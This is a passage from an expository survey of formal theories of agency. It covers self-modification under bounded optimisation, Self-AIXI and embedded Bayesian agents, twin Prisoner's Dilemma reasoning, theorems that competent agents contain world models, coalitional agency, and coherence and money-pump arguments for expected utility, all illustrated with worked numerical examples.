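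It also assumes perfect optimisation, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that the guarantee fails without it. Suppose each choice may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps, the agent's loss of future value can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

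up to a constant factor. The growth comes from discounting. A loss that starts at step $t$ looks $\gamma^{t-1}$ times as large from the first step, so an error that seems tiny when the agent rewrites itself can be severe when its effects arrive. With a discount of 0.99 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the formula passes 1 after about 460 steps and reaches 100, everything the agent could have earned, after about 920.

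Mistaken knowledge does not compound this way. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most about 2 out of 100, however long it runs, because it never makes a change that looks harmful under its nearly correct utility function. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that an actual imperfect optimiser may deteriorate less. Their result still weakens the practical case for relying on goal preservation, since every real agent optimises imperfectly.

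### Self-AIXI

The agents in these models know their own policies. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has to learn what its policy is. Hutter's AIXI plans all its later acts in advance, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them from its past behaviour. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, the agent has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, like AIXI's, and a separate mixture $\zeta$ of policies it might be running. Its rule is

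$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi^{\zeta}}(h_t,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}$ is the expected reward from taking act $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts.

The agent optimises only its next act, but it can come to choose as if it were planning much further ahead. Each of its past acts was the best immediate choice given its predictions at the time. As $\zeta$ learns this pattern, it predicts that later acts will be chosen the same way. Once its predictions include one step of planning, optimising the next act against them amounts to planning two steps, and the process can repeat. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict the results of its own short searches, uses a similar method.

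Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's choices approach AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is, roughly, that the agent doesn't end up much further from the best policy by departing from its predicted actions than by following them. They conjectured that this holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fixed number of planning steps, some environment and some programming language for weighting the hypotheses prevent the agent from ever settling on the best policy, even though one of its hypotheses is true.

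The box problem can produce a trap of this sort. Suppose an agent like Self-AIXI faces the box every day and starts with the belief that it follows through 80 per cent of the time. It assigns looking a value of 4.6, so it opens the box at once. If it looked, it would then choose the better option, because it optimises each immediate act. But it never looks, so it never learns that its self-model is too pessimistic. Planning two steps ahead would avoid the trap here, but a longer chain of choices could trap an agent that plans only two steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents that plan further and further ahead over time approach the policy that is best by their own beliefs.

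### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI separates what it learns about itself from what it learns about the world. Its acts change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents instead have a single set of hypotheses, the "universes" mentioned earlier. Each universe $\lambda$ assigns a probability to every act and observation. Weighting the universes by the agent's beliefs $w(\lambda)$ gives a mixture $\rho$, which factors into a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$ and an environment model $\rho(x\mid h,a)$.

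The agent updates its beliefs twice at each step, once when it acts and once when it observes the result:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a,x)=w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\frac{\lambda(x\mid h,a)}{\rho(x\mid h,a)}.$$

A decoupled agent updates only on its observations. An embedded agent also treats its own actions as evidence, and it can learn about the world from them when something in its surroundings works the same way it does. This could be a relative who shares many of its genes, another AI system built on the same base model, or a stranger who has reached the same solution to the same problem.

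Meulemans and colleagues call these *functional similarities*. They measure the similarity between the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ in a universe by

$$\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

which is positive when the agent thinks the two more likely to occur together than they would be by chance. If it is zero for every universe, the embedded agent chooses exactly as a decoupled one would.

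The agent can use the mixture to choose in two ways. For an *embedded best response*, it replaces the self-model with a candidate policy $\pi$, giving

$$\rho^\pi(h)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\rho(x_t\mid h_t,a_t),$$

and picks the $\pi$ with the highest expected reward. The self-model has no direct part in this calculation. The agent's beliefs about itself affect its choice only through what each act would reveal about the universe. (A suitably designed decoupled agent could make the same choices.) A *one-step planner* relies on the self-model much more, since, like Self-AIXI, it picks the best immediate act on the assumption that the self-model correctly predicts the rest.

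An agent with the 80 per cent self-model therefore looks into the box if it computes a best response and opens the box at once if it is a one-step planner. If the distractions are real, looking lowers the best-response agent's reward by 0.4 on average. If they are imaginary, opening at once lowers the one-step planner's reward by 1. Both agents maximise expected reward and differ only in which acts they treat as choices and which as facts to predict.

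### When self-prediction becomes accurate

Meulemans and colleagues proved that if the mixture gives the true universe a positive weight, the agent's predictions of all its future actions and observations approach the true probabilities, with probability 1. Game theorists call the positive-weight condition a *grain of truth*. The theorem does not require a stable environment, so it also covers a world full of other learning agents.

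The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. If the agent's policy is missing from its hypotheses, adding a universe with that policy changes the mixture. This may change the agent's best policy, and the new policy may also be missing. When two agents model each other, adding to one agent's hypotheses can change the other's policy in the same way. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI.

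One solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely output of any program, including programs that consult the same device. Meulemans and colleagues extended it to embedded agents. They also devised an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. The oracle may treat programs that never finish as giving arbitrary answers. The inductor leaves those programs out, but it requires all the agents to have the same prior and limits how far ahead they can plan. The constructions show that an agent can consistently predict itself and others like it without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict", but neither device is computable, so a machine could not run them.

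### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The effect of treating one's own act as evidence is clearest in the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, where two agents running the same program each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let $m$ be the probability that the other player's act matches the agent's own, whichever act that is. Cooperating is worth $3m$, and defecting is worth $m+5(1-m)=5-4m$. Cooperating is better when $m$ is above 5/7. By this reasoning, exact copies should both cooperate, because their acts always match.

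An embedded agent can reach such a figure without being sure that the other player is a copy. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance of this, and that an unrelated player would be equally likely to cooperate or defect. It has no expectation about its own act either. Its beliefs before acting are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Agent defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

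If the agent supposes that it cooperates, only the top row remains, and the other player cooperates with probability 3/4. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2.25, compared with 2 for defecting. By this calculation, cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the agent's probability that it faces a copy is above 3/7.

Meulemans and colleagues show that copies who care only about the current round can also discover their similarity by playing repeatedly. Suppose each player initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the other being a copy. Both defect at first. Each matching choice doubles the odds that they are copies, because a copy was certain to make the same choice and an unrelated player had only an even chance of doing so. After three rounds the probability is 0.47, just above the 3/7 needed for cooperation, and both cooperate from the fourth round on.

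The outcome depends heavily on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues also give some weight to unrelated players who defect for ever. No amount of mutual defection can rule these players out, so agents that start with too little confidence that they are copies never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high starting probability because copies are simpler to describe. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent has to describe that agent only once, so it is about half as long as a program with two different agents of similar complexity. They also proved that, in any programming language, a prior that favours short programs links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree, but the theorem does not establish how strong the link will be in a particular game.

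### Equilibria among similar agents

Game theorists usually predict the outcome of a game by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing its policy while everyone else's stayed the same. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Meulemans and colleagues object that if the players are similar, one player's change of policy may be evidence that the others' policies are different too.

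In an *embedded equilibrium*, all players share a probability distribution over possible universes, which determines what each would infer if it departed from its actual policy. If nearly all the probability is on universes where the twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A twin that considered defecting would infer that the other was almost certainly defecting too, and would expect a payoff of about 1 instead of 3. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium under this distribution, because a twin that considered cooperating would expect about 3 instead of 1. If the distribution treats the players as independent, embedded equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium and both twins defect.

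In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player correctly predicts what actually happens, but players can hold different beliefs about what a departure would imply. Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents in a repeated game approach such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every act a positive probability. If the agents also share the same mixture, play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

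These results assume that each agent knows its own rewards and sees what the others do. In more general environments, the subjective version excludes almost nothing, because Meulemans and colleagues proved that any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium with suitable beliefs. An agent might keep to a poor policy because it believes that any departure would lead to disaster, and so never collect the evidence that would correct this belief. This can happen to decoupled agents too, but embedded agents can also take their own departure from a policy as evidence that they live in a bad universe. A theorist therefore needs to know such agents' priors to predict what they will do.

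### The causal objection

The reasoning that leads twins to cooperate belongs to *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that the agent performs it. Supporters of *causal decision theory* reject this reasoning because they hold that an agent should judge an act by its effects, and cooperating has no effect on the twin's choice. Defecting yields more whatever the twin does, 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects.

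In Meulemans and colleagues' framework, the theories differ only in the weights an agent uses to predict its next observation:

$$\text{evidential: }\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(x\mid h,a),\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(x\mid h,a).$$

A causal agent learns from its observations but does not treat the act it is considering as evidence. Given the beliefs in the table above, it thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 1/2 whatever the agent itself does, so it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

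Causal theorists can support their view with cases in which acting for the sake of good news looks foolish. Suppose people who are about to catch a cold are less likely to go running. A run would then be evidence of good health, but someone who runs for that reason does nothing to prevent a cold. Evidential theorists can answer that the runner already knows how tired they feel, and that once they take this into account, the decision to run is no further evidence. This answer doesn't apply to the twins' case, because the twins share the decision process itself, and neither can observe its result before deciding.

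Meulemans and colleagues accept that causal decision theory is right for an agent that stands outside the system it models and intervenes in it. But they argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of what happens in the universe, so treating its choice as an intervention ignores evidence. They say this makes the agent's predictions less accurate and its results worse, since twins that use evidential decision theory get 3 each and twins that use causal decision theory get 1 each.

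Neither consideration is decisive. Two causal twins who know their own theory can correctly predict that both will defect, so they need not be mistaken about anything that happens. As for results, a causal theorist will say that the evidential twins did better because each had a cooperative partner, and that either could have got 5 by defecting. The evidential theorist replies that a twin who defected would not have had a cooperative partner. They disagree about what would have happened if a twin had acted differently, and no record of play can settle that. Meulemans and colleagues also justify their choice on the practical ground that current AI models learn conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

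### Inferring one's own actions

Active inference has its own version of an agent that predicts itself. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call anything with a boundary between inside and outside a "particle". The boundary consists of *sensory* states and *active* states, roughly what the particle senses and what it does. The active states influence the internal states directly in an *ordinary* particle, but only through the sensory states in a *strange* one.

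A strange particle has no direct access to its own actions, much like a person who could tell where their arm was only by seeing and feeling it. Its actions are among the hidden causes of what it senses, and its internal states behave as if they were inferring those actions along with the state of the outside world. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour, because inferring their own actions gives them "apparent autonomy or agency".

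According to Friston and colleagues, a strange particle looks as if it believes that it will follow its most likely path, undisturbed by random fluctuations. That path minimises expected free energy, so the particle in effect expects itself to seek what it prefers and to gather information. Its self-model thus comes from its preferences, whereas Self-AIXI learns its self-model from its past acts. In the version of the box problem with a safe payment of 5.3, opening the box scored 5.69 and taking the payment 5.3. If the probability of an act is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, as in the derivation from physics, the agent expects to open the box with probability

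$$\frac{e^{5.69}}{e^{5.69}+e^{5.3}}\approx 0.6.$$

An expected utility maximiser with the same self-model would still take the payment, so the self-model does not explain the agent's preference for the box. Like that derivation, the account of strange particles is an as-if description. It applies to anything whose parts influence each other in the right pattern, whether or not it explicitly represents itself.

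## Leaving the procedure open and deriving structure from competence

Each view examined so far starts with a rule of choice and works out how an agent following it would behave. A theorist can instead assume only that an agent succeeds in many different situations and prove what it must contain. Such a proof would apply to a firm, an octopus and a neural network even if each chose by a different rule, and it would also apply to agents that violate the usual axioms. *General agents contain world models* notes that current AI systems do not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern or Savage axioms, so a theory that assumes them may not describe any existing AI system.

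### What selection favours

John Wentworth calls results of this kind *selection theorems*. Natural selection, machine training and commercial competition all keep some agents and discard others. A selection theorem is a result about the agents that such a process will keep across a broad class of environments. *Selection Theorems* describes the aim as finding an agent's "type signature", a programming term for the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. Theorists differ, for example, over whether a utility function takes as input the outcomes of bets, states of the world or whole histories. Human goals seem to concern things that people represent but never observe directly, such as a friend's happiness.

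A theorem need not settle all of this at once. *Selection Theorems*, for example, describes a result about agents with internal state, whose choices can depend on their past actions. If such an agent avoids waste, it behaves like a committee whose members have different utility functions, and it never passes up a change that would help one member without hurting another. The result does not determine whether the agent has a world-model.

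Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an early attempt, the *good regulator theorem*, in 1970. It proves that an ideal controller's act can be a fixed function of the system's state. This is much weaker than the common summary, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, because the function may give the same act in every state. For example, a shopkeeper in a desert town who never puts the umbrella rack out is a perfect regulator in this sense and needs to know nothing about the weather. Later theorems avoid the problem by requiring success at many tasks, so that no single response works for all of them.

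### A causal model from robust choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps choosing well after someone changes its environment must have learned how the relevant parts of that environment affect one another. They proved this by giving a method for extracting that knowledge from the agent's choices.

The box problem illustrates the method. Suppose a machine fills the box, and an observer has noticed that a switch on the machine is usually on when the box is full. The switch may cause the machine to add a prize, or a prize may trip the switch as it drops in. The observer cannot tell which from the correlation alone, but knows an agent that understands the machine. The agent can open the box, which contains either 10 or nothing, or take the safe payment of 4.

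The observer offers the agent a mixture of two arrangements. With probability $q$, the observer turns the switch on and lets the machine run, and otherwise the observer leaves the box empty. If the machine adds a prize with probability $s$ when someone turns the switch on, the box is full with probability $qs$, and the agent should open it when $10qs$ is above 4. The observer raises $q$ from 0 and watches for the point at which the agent changes its choice. If this happens at $q=0.5$, then

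$$s=\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.8.$$

The observer then does the same with the switch off, putting a prize in the box by hand whenever the machine does not run. The agent opens the box when $q$ is low and stops opening it at some higher value. If it stops at $q=0.75$, the machine adds a prize with probability 0.2 when the switch is off. Turning the switch on therefore makes a prize more likely, and the observer has learned this without seeing inside the box.

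The theorem applies this idea to any finite number of variables. It has four main assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables matter.
- The agent knows what change someone has made. It chooses well after any change that sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and after any random mixture of such changes.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
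- The agent's act does not influence anything that goes on to affect its utility, just as opening the box does not alter what is in it.

If the agent always chooses optimally, its choices determine the complete causal structure and all the probabilities for everything that influences its utility. The only exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely the payoffs vary but never their average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. In the example, an agent that could lose up to 0.2 by its choice might switch its choice anywhere between $q=0.475$ and $q=0.525$, and the observer's estimate of $s$ would lie between 0.76 and 0.84.

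Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents whose actions change their environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" is the technical term for this case.

### A world-model from pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed, whereas Richens and Everitt vary the environment. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and $n$ is its *depth*. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and its laws do not change. Every state is reachable from every other.

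To extract the model, an observer sets the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button puts a prize in the box with unknown probability $p$, and the agent can empty the box and try again. The observer asks for ten presses and has the agent choose in advance between two targets, "at most $k$ prizes" and "more than $k$ prizes". A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 6 and "at most $k$" from $k=7$ onwards, then the median number of prizes is seven, and $p$ must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. A hundred presses would narrow this range to a width of about 0.01.

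An imperfect agent's choices are less precise, but the estimate $\hat p$ still satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a given $\delta$, the bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, it is 0.075 at a depth of 100 and 0.037 at a depth of 400. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must have an accurate model if it does so on very long tasks, since the bound at a depth of 1,000 is 0.07. The model may still be inaccurate about rare events, because an error of 0.01, though small in absolute terms, may be several times their true probability.

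A second theorem explains why a depth of 1 gives no useful bound. An agent that only has to fill the box with its next press needs to know which button is best, but not how good any of them is, so its policy could be the same whether the best button works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Only agents that pursue goals over several steps need world-models.

The paper's experiments used an environment with 20 states and 5 acts. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as one over the square root of the depth.

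Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from an agent's choices, but these represent the agent's own beliefs and may be very inaccurate. The extraction method recovers the true probabilities, because an agent with very inaccurate beliefs would fail too often to count as competent.

Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a switch and the contents of a box always change at the same instant. An agent that can predict both together can pursue any goal concerning them without knowing which causes the other. But if someone jams the switch, the agent has to know whether the contents will still change.

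### Average performance and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings and fail badly at some tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows for all three. It requires only that the agent have low *average* regret over a family of tests. Regret is how far the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance.

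Each test is a bet on whether some event will follow from a prescribed series of acts. Let the *margin* $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and 1/2. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12-m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, it loses $2mw$ from its chance of success, so its regret is

$$\delta=\frac{2mw}{\tfrac12+m}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

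With a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins three times in four, and a wrong bet gives up 2/3 of that chance of winning. A regret of 0.1 then means that the agent bets wrongly 15 per cent of the time. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the agent must have some way of telling which event is likelier. With a margin of 0.05, the same regret would allow wrong bets 55 per cent of the time, and an agent that tossed a coin would pass. Low regret is therefore evidence of what an agent knows only if enough of the tests have a clear right answer.

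Weakening the assumption weakens the guarantee. When the agent can see the whole state, Nayebi's upper bound on the average error in the recovered model includes a term at least as large as the average regret, however deep the goals are. This is because an agent with low average regret may be very bad at a few kinds of task and may know nothing about the events they involve.

Competence also requires memory when part of the state is hidden. Suppose an agent looked into the box yesterday, and today the lid is closed. The box now looks the same whether the agent saw a prize in it or found it empty. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the two cases, it will make the same bets in both. Whenever the right bets are opposite, its probabilities of betting wrongly in the two cases then add up to 1. With margins of at least 0.25, its average regret over the two cases is at least 1/3, so an agent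 with less regret than this must remember what it saw.

Bets at even odds show only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. Savage measured an agent's opinions in much the same way.

Nayebi also concludes that if tests call for opposite bets on the same observation in good times and bad, a competent agent must keep track of which times it is in. Nayebi compares this lasting internal variable to an emotion, without claiming that the agent feels anything. Two agents that do well on the same tests and store nothing they do not need must sort their experiences into the same categories. But Nayebi stresses that what is necessary depends on the tasks, since an agent can do well without making distinctions that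 the tests do not require.

### What the theorems take for granted

All three results assume that someone has given the agent a goal and that there is a way to tell whether it succeeded. This suits a robot that follows instructions better than an animal whose goals nobody has specified. Levine argues that we still need precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let us measure an AI system's goals, and theorems that take the goal as an input cannot supply such a definition of "goal".

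The measure of success can also bring back an assumption about the decision procedure. Richens and Everitt measure regret in expected utility, so their method gives the wrong result for an agent that is competent but cautious. An agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule with $r(P)=P^2$ opens the box when $10(qs)^2$ is above 4, or when $qs$ is above about 0.63. If $s$ is 0.8, it switches at $q=0.79$, and an observer who took it for an expected utility maximiser would put $s$ at 0.51. Under the theorem, the agent's caution counts as error even though it understands the machine perfectly.

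The other two theorems are closer to neutral, because their tasks end only in success or failure. An agent that follows expected utility or Buchak's rule will choose the act with the higher chance of success, and so will a maxmin agent that knows the probabilities.

The proofs show that someone with access to the agent's policy could work out the model from it, but none of them shows that the agent uses the model. An enormous table listing a suitable act for every goal and history would pass the tests, and someone could recover the transition probabilities from it, even though the table doesn't plan or predict.

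None of the three theorems yields a self-model either. Richens and Everitt exclude changes to the agent's own decision. The model in *General agents contain world models* gives the probability of each result if the agent performs a certain act, but not the probability that the agent will perform it. Nayebi's tests prescribe the acts in advance. All three therefore allow the agent to be decoupled. Adding bets on the agent's own behaviour would not easily fix this, because an agent can win a bet on its next act by choosing the act it bet on.

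### Hypotheses that keep their promises

A theory can also constrain how an agent learns to choose, without specifying the beliefs or calculations behind each choice. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) take this approach in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* because they reject *logical omniscience*, the assumption that an agent can carry out every relevant computation. They point out that this assumption leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent, as it does when other players predict what the agent will do.

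Their agent considers hypotheses that recommend acts and promise rewards. It must test, infinitely often, every hypothesis that a computer could evaluate efficiently, and it must follow the hypotheses that keep their promises of high reward. The agent could do this by holding an auction in which each hypothesis bids for control of the next decision, pays its bid if it wins and receives whatever reward follows. Suppose the agent faces the original box problem every day. A hypothesis that recommends opening the box at once and promises 8 can win at first, but it earns only 5 on average, so it loses an average of 3 per win until it runs out of money. A hypothesis that recommends looking first and promises 6 can keep paying its bids.

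The requirement to keep testing would make this agent eventually look, which the Self-AIXI-like agent never did. But the requirement is dangerous where mistakes are permanent, since some hypothesis will recommend the act that destroys the agent. Testing "infinitely often" is also only a long-run condition, so it places no limit on how badly the agent may do in its first thousand decisions.

The theory also allows many outcomes in games. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies such agents can settle on. Folk theorems typically show that almost any outcome is possible if it gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the agents might get 3 each from steady cooperation, or much less.

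### Agents as coalitions

*Coalitional agency* is a more radical proposal that nobody has yet turned into a full mathematical theory. On this view, an agent is a group of smaller agents with their own beliefs and goals, which compete, cooperate and agree on a shared decision procedure through bargaining. A general theory should then describe the bargaining instead of fixing its result. The smaller agents may be coalitions themselves, so the same account might apply to a habit, a person, a company and a country.

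The proposal starts from a difficulty with merging expected utility maximisers. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group never goes against a preference that all its members share, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose two members each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Maximising the weighted sum means giving all the cake to the member with the larger weight, or, if the weights are equal, being indifferent to who gets it. The members might prefer to toss a coin for it, but an expected utility maximiser cannot strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

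The weights also depend on what the members report about their own wishes, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. "I cut, you choose" avoids this problem. It guarantees each member at least half the cake by its own valuation, and neither has to trust the other. Supporters of coalitional agency expect members to favour procedures of this kind, in which honesty is each member's best strategy. In one version, the members trade in a prediction market whose prices serve as the agent's beliefs, bid in auctions for control of its actions, and vote to set its goal.

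Critics reply that such arrangements waste resources. Suppose that each day the group can buy either two cakes for one member or one for the other, and a fair coin decides which member's cakes are cheap. If the members split the budget equally, each gets 0.75 cakes a day on average. If they always buy for the member whose cakes are cheap, as an expected utility maximiser with equal weights would, each averages 1. Both members should therefore agree in advance to merge into such a maximiser. Supporters answer that the agreement must still hold after the coin toss. Each day one member gets nothing, and if that member can back out, the other may prefer a smaller but certain share.

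Another objection is that many agents are not coalitions. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula pursues a goal but has no members that bargain. If every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end. Supporters can accept that it ends in simple parts with one narrow task, such as picking up a cup, where planning hardly differs from habit. They can also accept that an agent with unlimited ability to plan would behave like AIXI. Their claim concerns the agents in between, whose parts may not share the same concepts. For example, a person's sense that a clever plan will fail can be worth heeding even if they can't state the worry in the plan's terms.

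### Does an open procedure predict too little?

A theory that permits almost any decision procedure may predict very little about what agents will do. A drone with an accurate map could deliver a pizza or a bomb, so proving that competent agents have world-models is not enough to predict how they will act.

Competence does support some predictions once we know the goal. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.9 and $\delta$ is 0.1, a competent agent will achieve it with probability at least 0.81, whatever procedure it uses. Part of Tarsney's argument about power also holds. If only the more powerful of two positions offers the outcome that is the agent's goal, a competent agent must choose that position, because otherwise it would certainly fail. If both positions offer the outcome, a competent agent may choose either, just as it could under expected utility.

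The gap appears when an agent has to trade one goal against another. An agent whose only goal is the prize of 10 will open the box, and one whose only goal is to get at least 4 will take the safe payment. Most agents care about both, and success at each goal separately does not determine how likely the prize must be before they open the box. Expected utility puts that threshold at 0.4 when utility equals payoff, while Buchak's rule, with the weighting used above, puts it at 0.63.

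Defenders of an open procedure can argue that a theory should make no prediction here, since competent agents may differ on the point and a definite prediction from the wrong rule would be worse than none. They can add that further theorems may narrow the range. Coalitional agency is meant to explain how an agent settles such trade-offs, but it would first need a theorem about which procedures the members adopt and under what conditions. Without one, an observer who knew every member's goals still could not predict whether the coalition would open the box.

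## Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

Competence at separate goals leaves open how an agent trades one goal against another. A well-known argument, which grew out of work by Omohundro and Yudkowsky, would narrow the possibilities by deriving expected utility maximisation from competence itself:

1. If an agent does not act as an expected utility maximiser, someone can exploit it, which means leading it through a series of choices to a result that is worse, by its own standards, than one it could have had.
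2. Highly capable agents are not exploitable.
3. Highly capable agents therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

The conclusion is only that the agents act as if they maximise expected utility, whatever they actually compute. The philosopher Adam Bales, who examined the argument in 2023, makes this conclusion useful by adding the premise that knowing it helps us predict what the agents will do. He rejects this premise and the other two.

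### What the theorems assume

Writers on AI safety have often supported the first premise by citing "coherence theorems". Such a theorem would show that an agent either acts as an expected utility maximiser or follows a dominated strategy, which is worse than another strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists, and that the cited theorems have other conclusions or assume part of what they would need to prove.

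| Theorem | Preference axioms assumed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Completeness, transitivity, continuity, independence | Preferences match expected utility |
| Savage | Completeness, transitivity, the sure-thing principle and several others | Preferences match expected utility for one probability function |
| Dutch book | None | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to certain losses |
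| Cox | None | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities |
| Complete class | Completeness and transitivity | Undominated policies minimise Bayes risk for some prior |

The first two theorems are not about losses, and the Dutch book and Cox theorems constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding exploitation requires expected utility, because it concerns dominated policies. But Wald assumed a loss function, which gives every outcome a number and so already ranks any two outcomes.

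Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions and that it is easy to prove something about exploitation. Let $m(X,Y)$ be the most an agent would pay to swap $X$ for $Y$, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. If no series of swaps that returns to its starting point ever costs the agent money, then

$$m(A,B)>0\ \text{ and }\ m(B,C)>0\quad\text{imply}\quad m(C,A)<0,$$

which rules out cycles. This is a real theorem, but an agent with a price for every swap can already compare everything. Thornley's objection survives in a narrower form: these theorems do not derive completeness from the absence of losses.

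Defenders of the axioms can use money-pump arguments, which rely on further assumptions about how a rational agent chooses. The most thorough set is in Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*, which uses them to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. It suffers no certain loss, because each penny removes some risk. Bales doubts that a capable agent must avoid this pattern, since an AI system that cared about suffering might reasonably pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of infinite suffering.

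The arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness. Gustafsson concluded in an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money pump for transitivity fails if a rational agent may have incomplete preferences. Most of the first premise therefore depends on completeness.

### Options an agent cannot compare

Suppose A is a Fabergé egg, A⁻ is the same egg with a small scratch, and B is a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between A and B or between A⁻ and B. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it, but this agent still has no preference between the egg and the album after the egg is scratched.

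No utility function fits these preferences. If options without a preference between them had equal utility, A and A⁻ would both have the same utility as B, although the agent prefers A to A⁻. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, worked out what remains when a theorist drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. In place of a single expected utility, the agent has a set of them, and it prefers one option to another when they all agree. Two utility functions are enough for the egg and the album:

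| | A | A⁻ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $u_2$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

(The maxmin agents described earlier also have a set, but they compare any two options by their worst cases, so their preferences are complete.)

Suppose the agent owns A, and a trader offers B in exchange for A and then A⁻ in exchange for B. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up with a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one. If it decides on each offer by tossing a coin, this happens one time in four.

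This trap is weaker than the cycle of swaps, where the agent strictly prefers each trade it makes. Here the agent may refuse the second offer, leaving the trader with an egg in exchange for an album. Gustafsson calls such a scheme "non-forcing" and accepts that it is a poor way to make money.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A for B will refuse A⁻. It can do so without acting against its preferences, because it does not prefer A⁻ to B.

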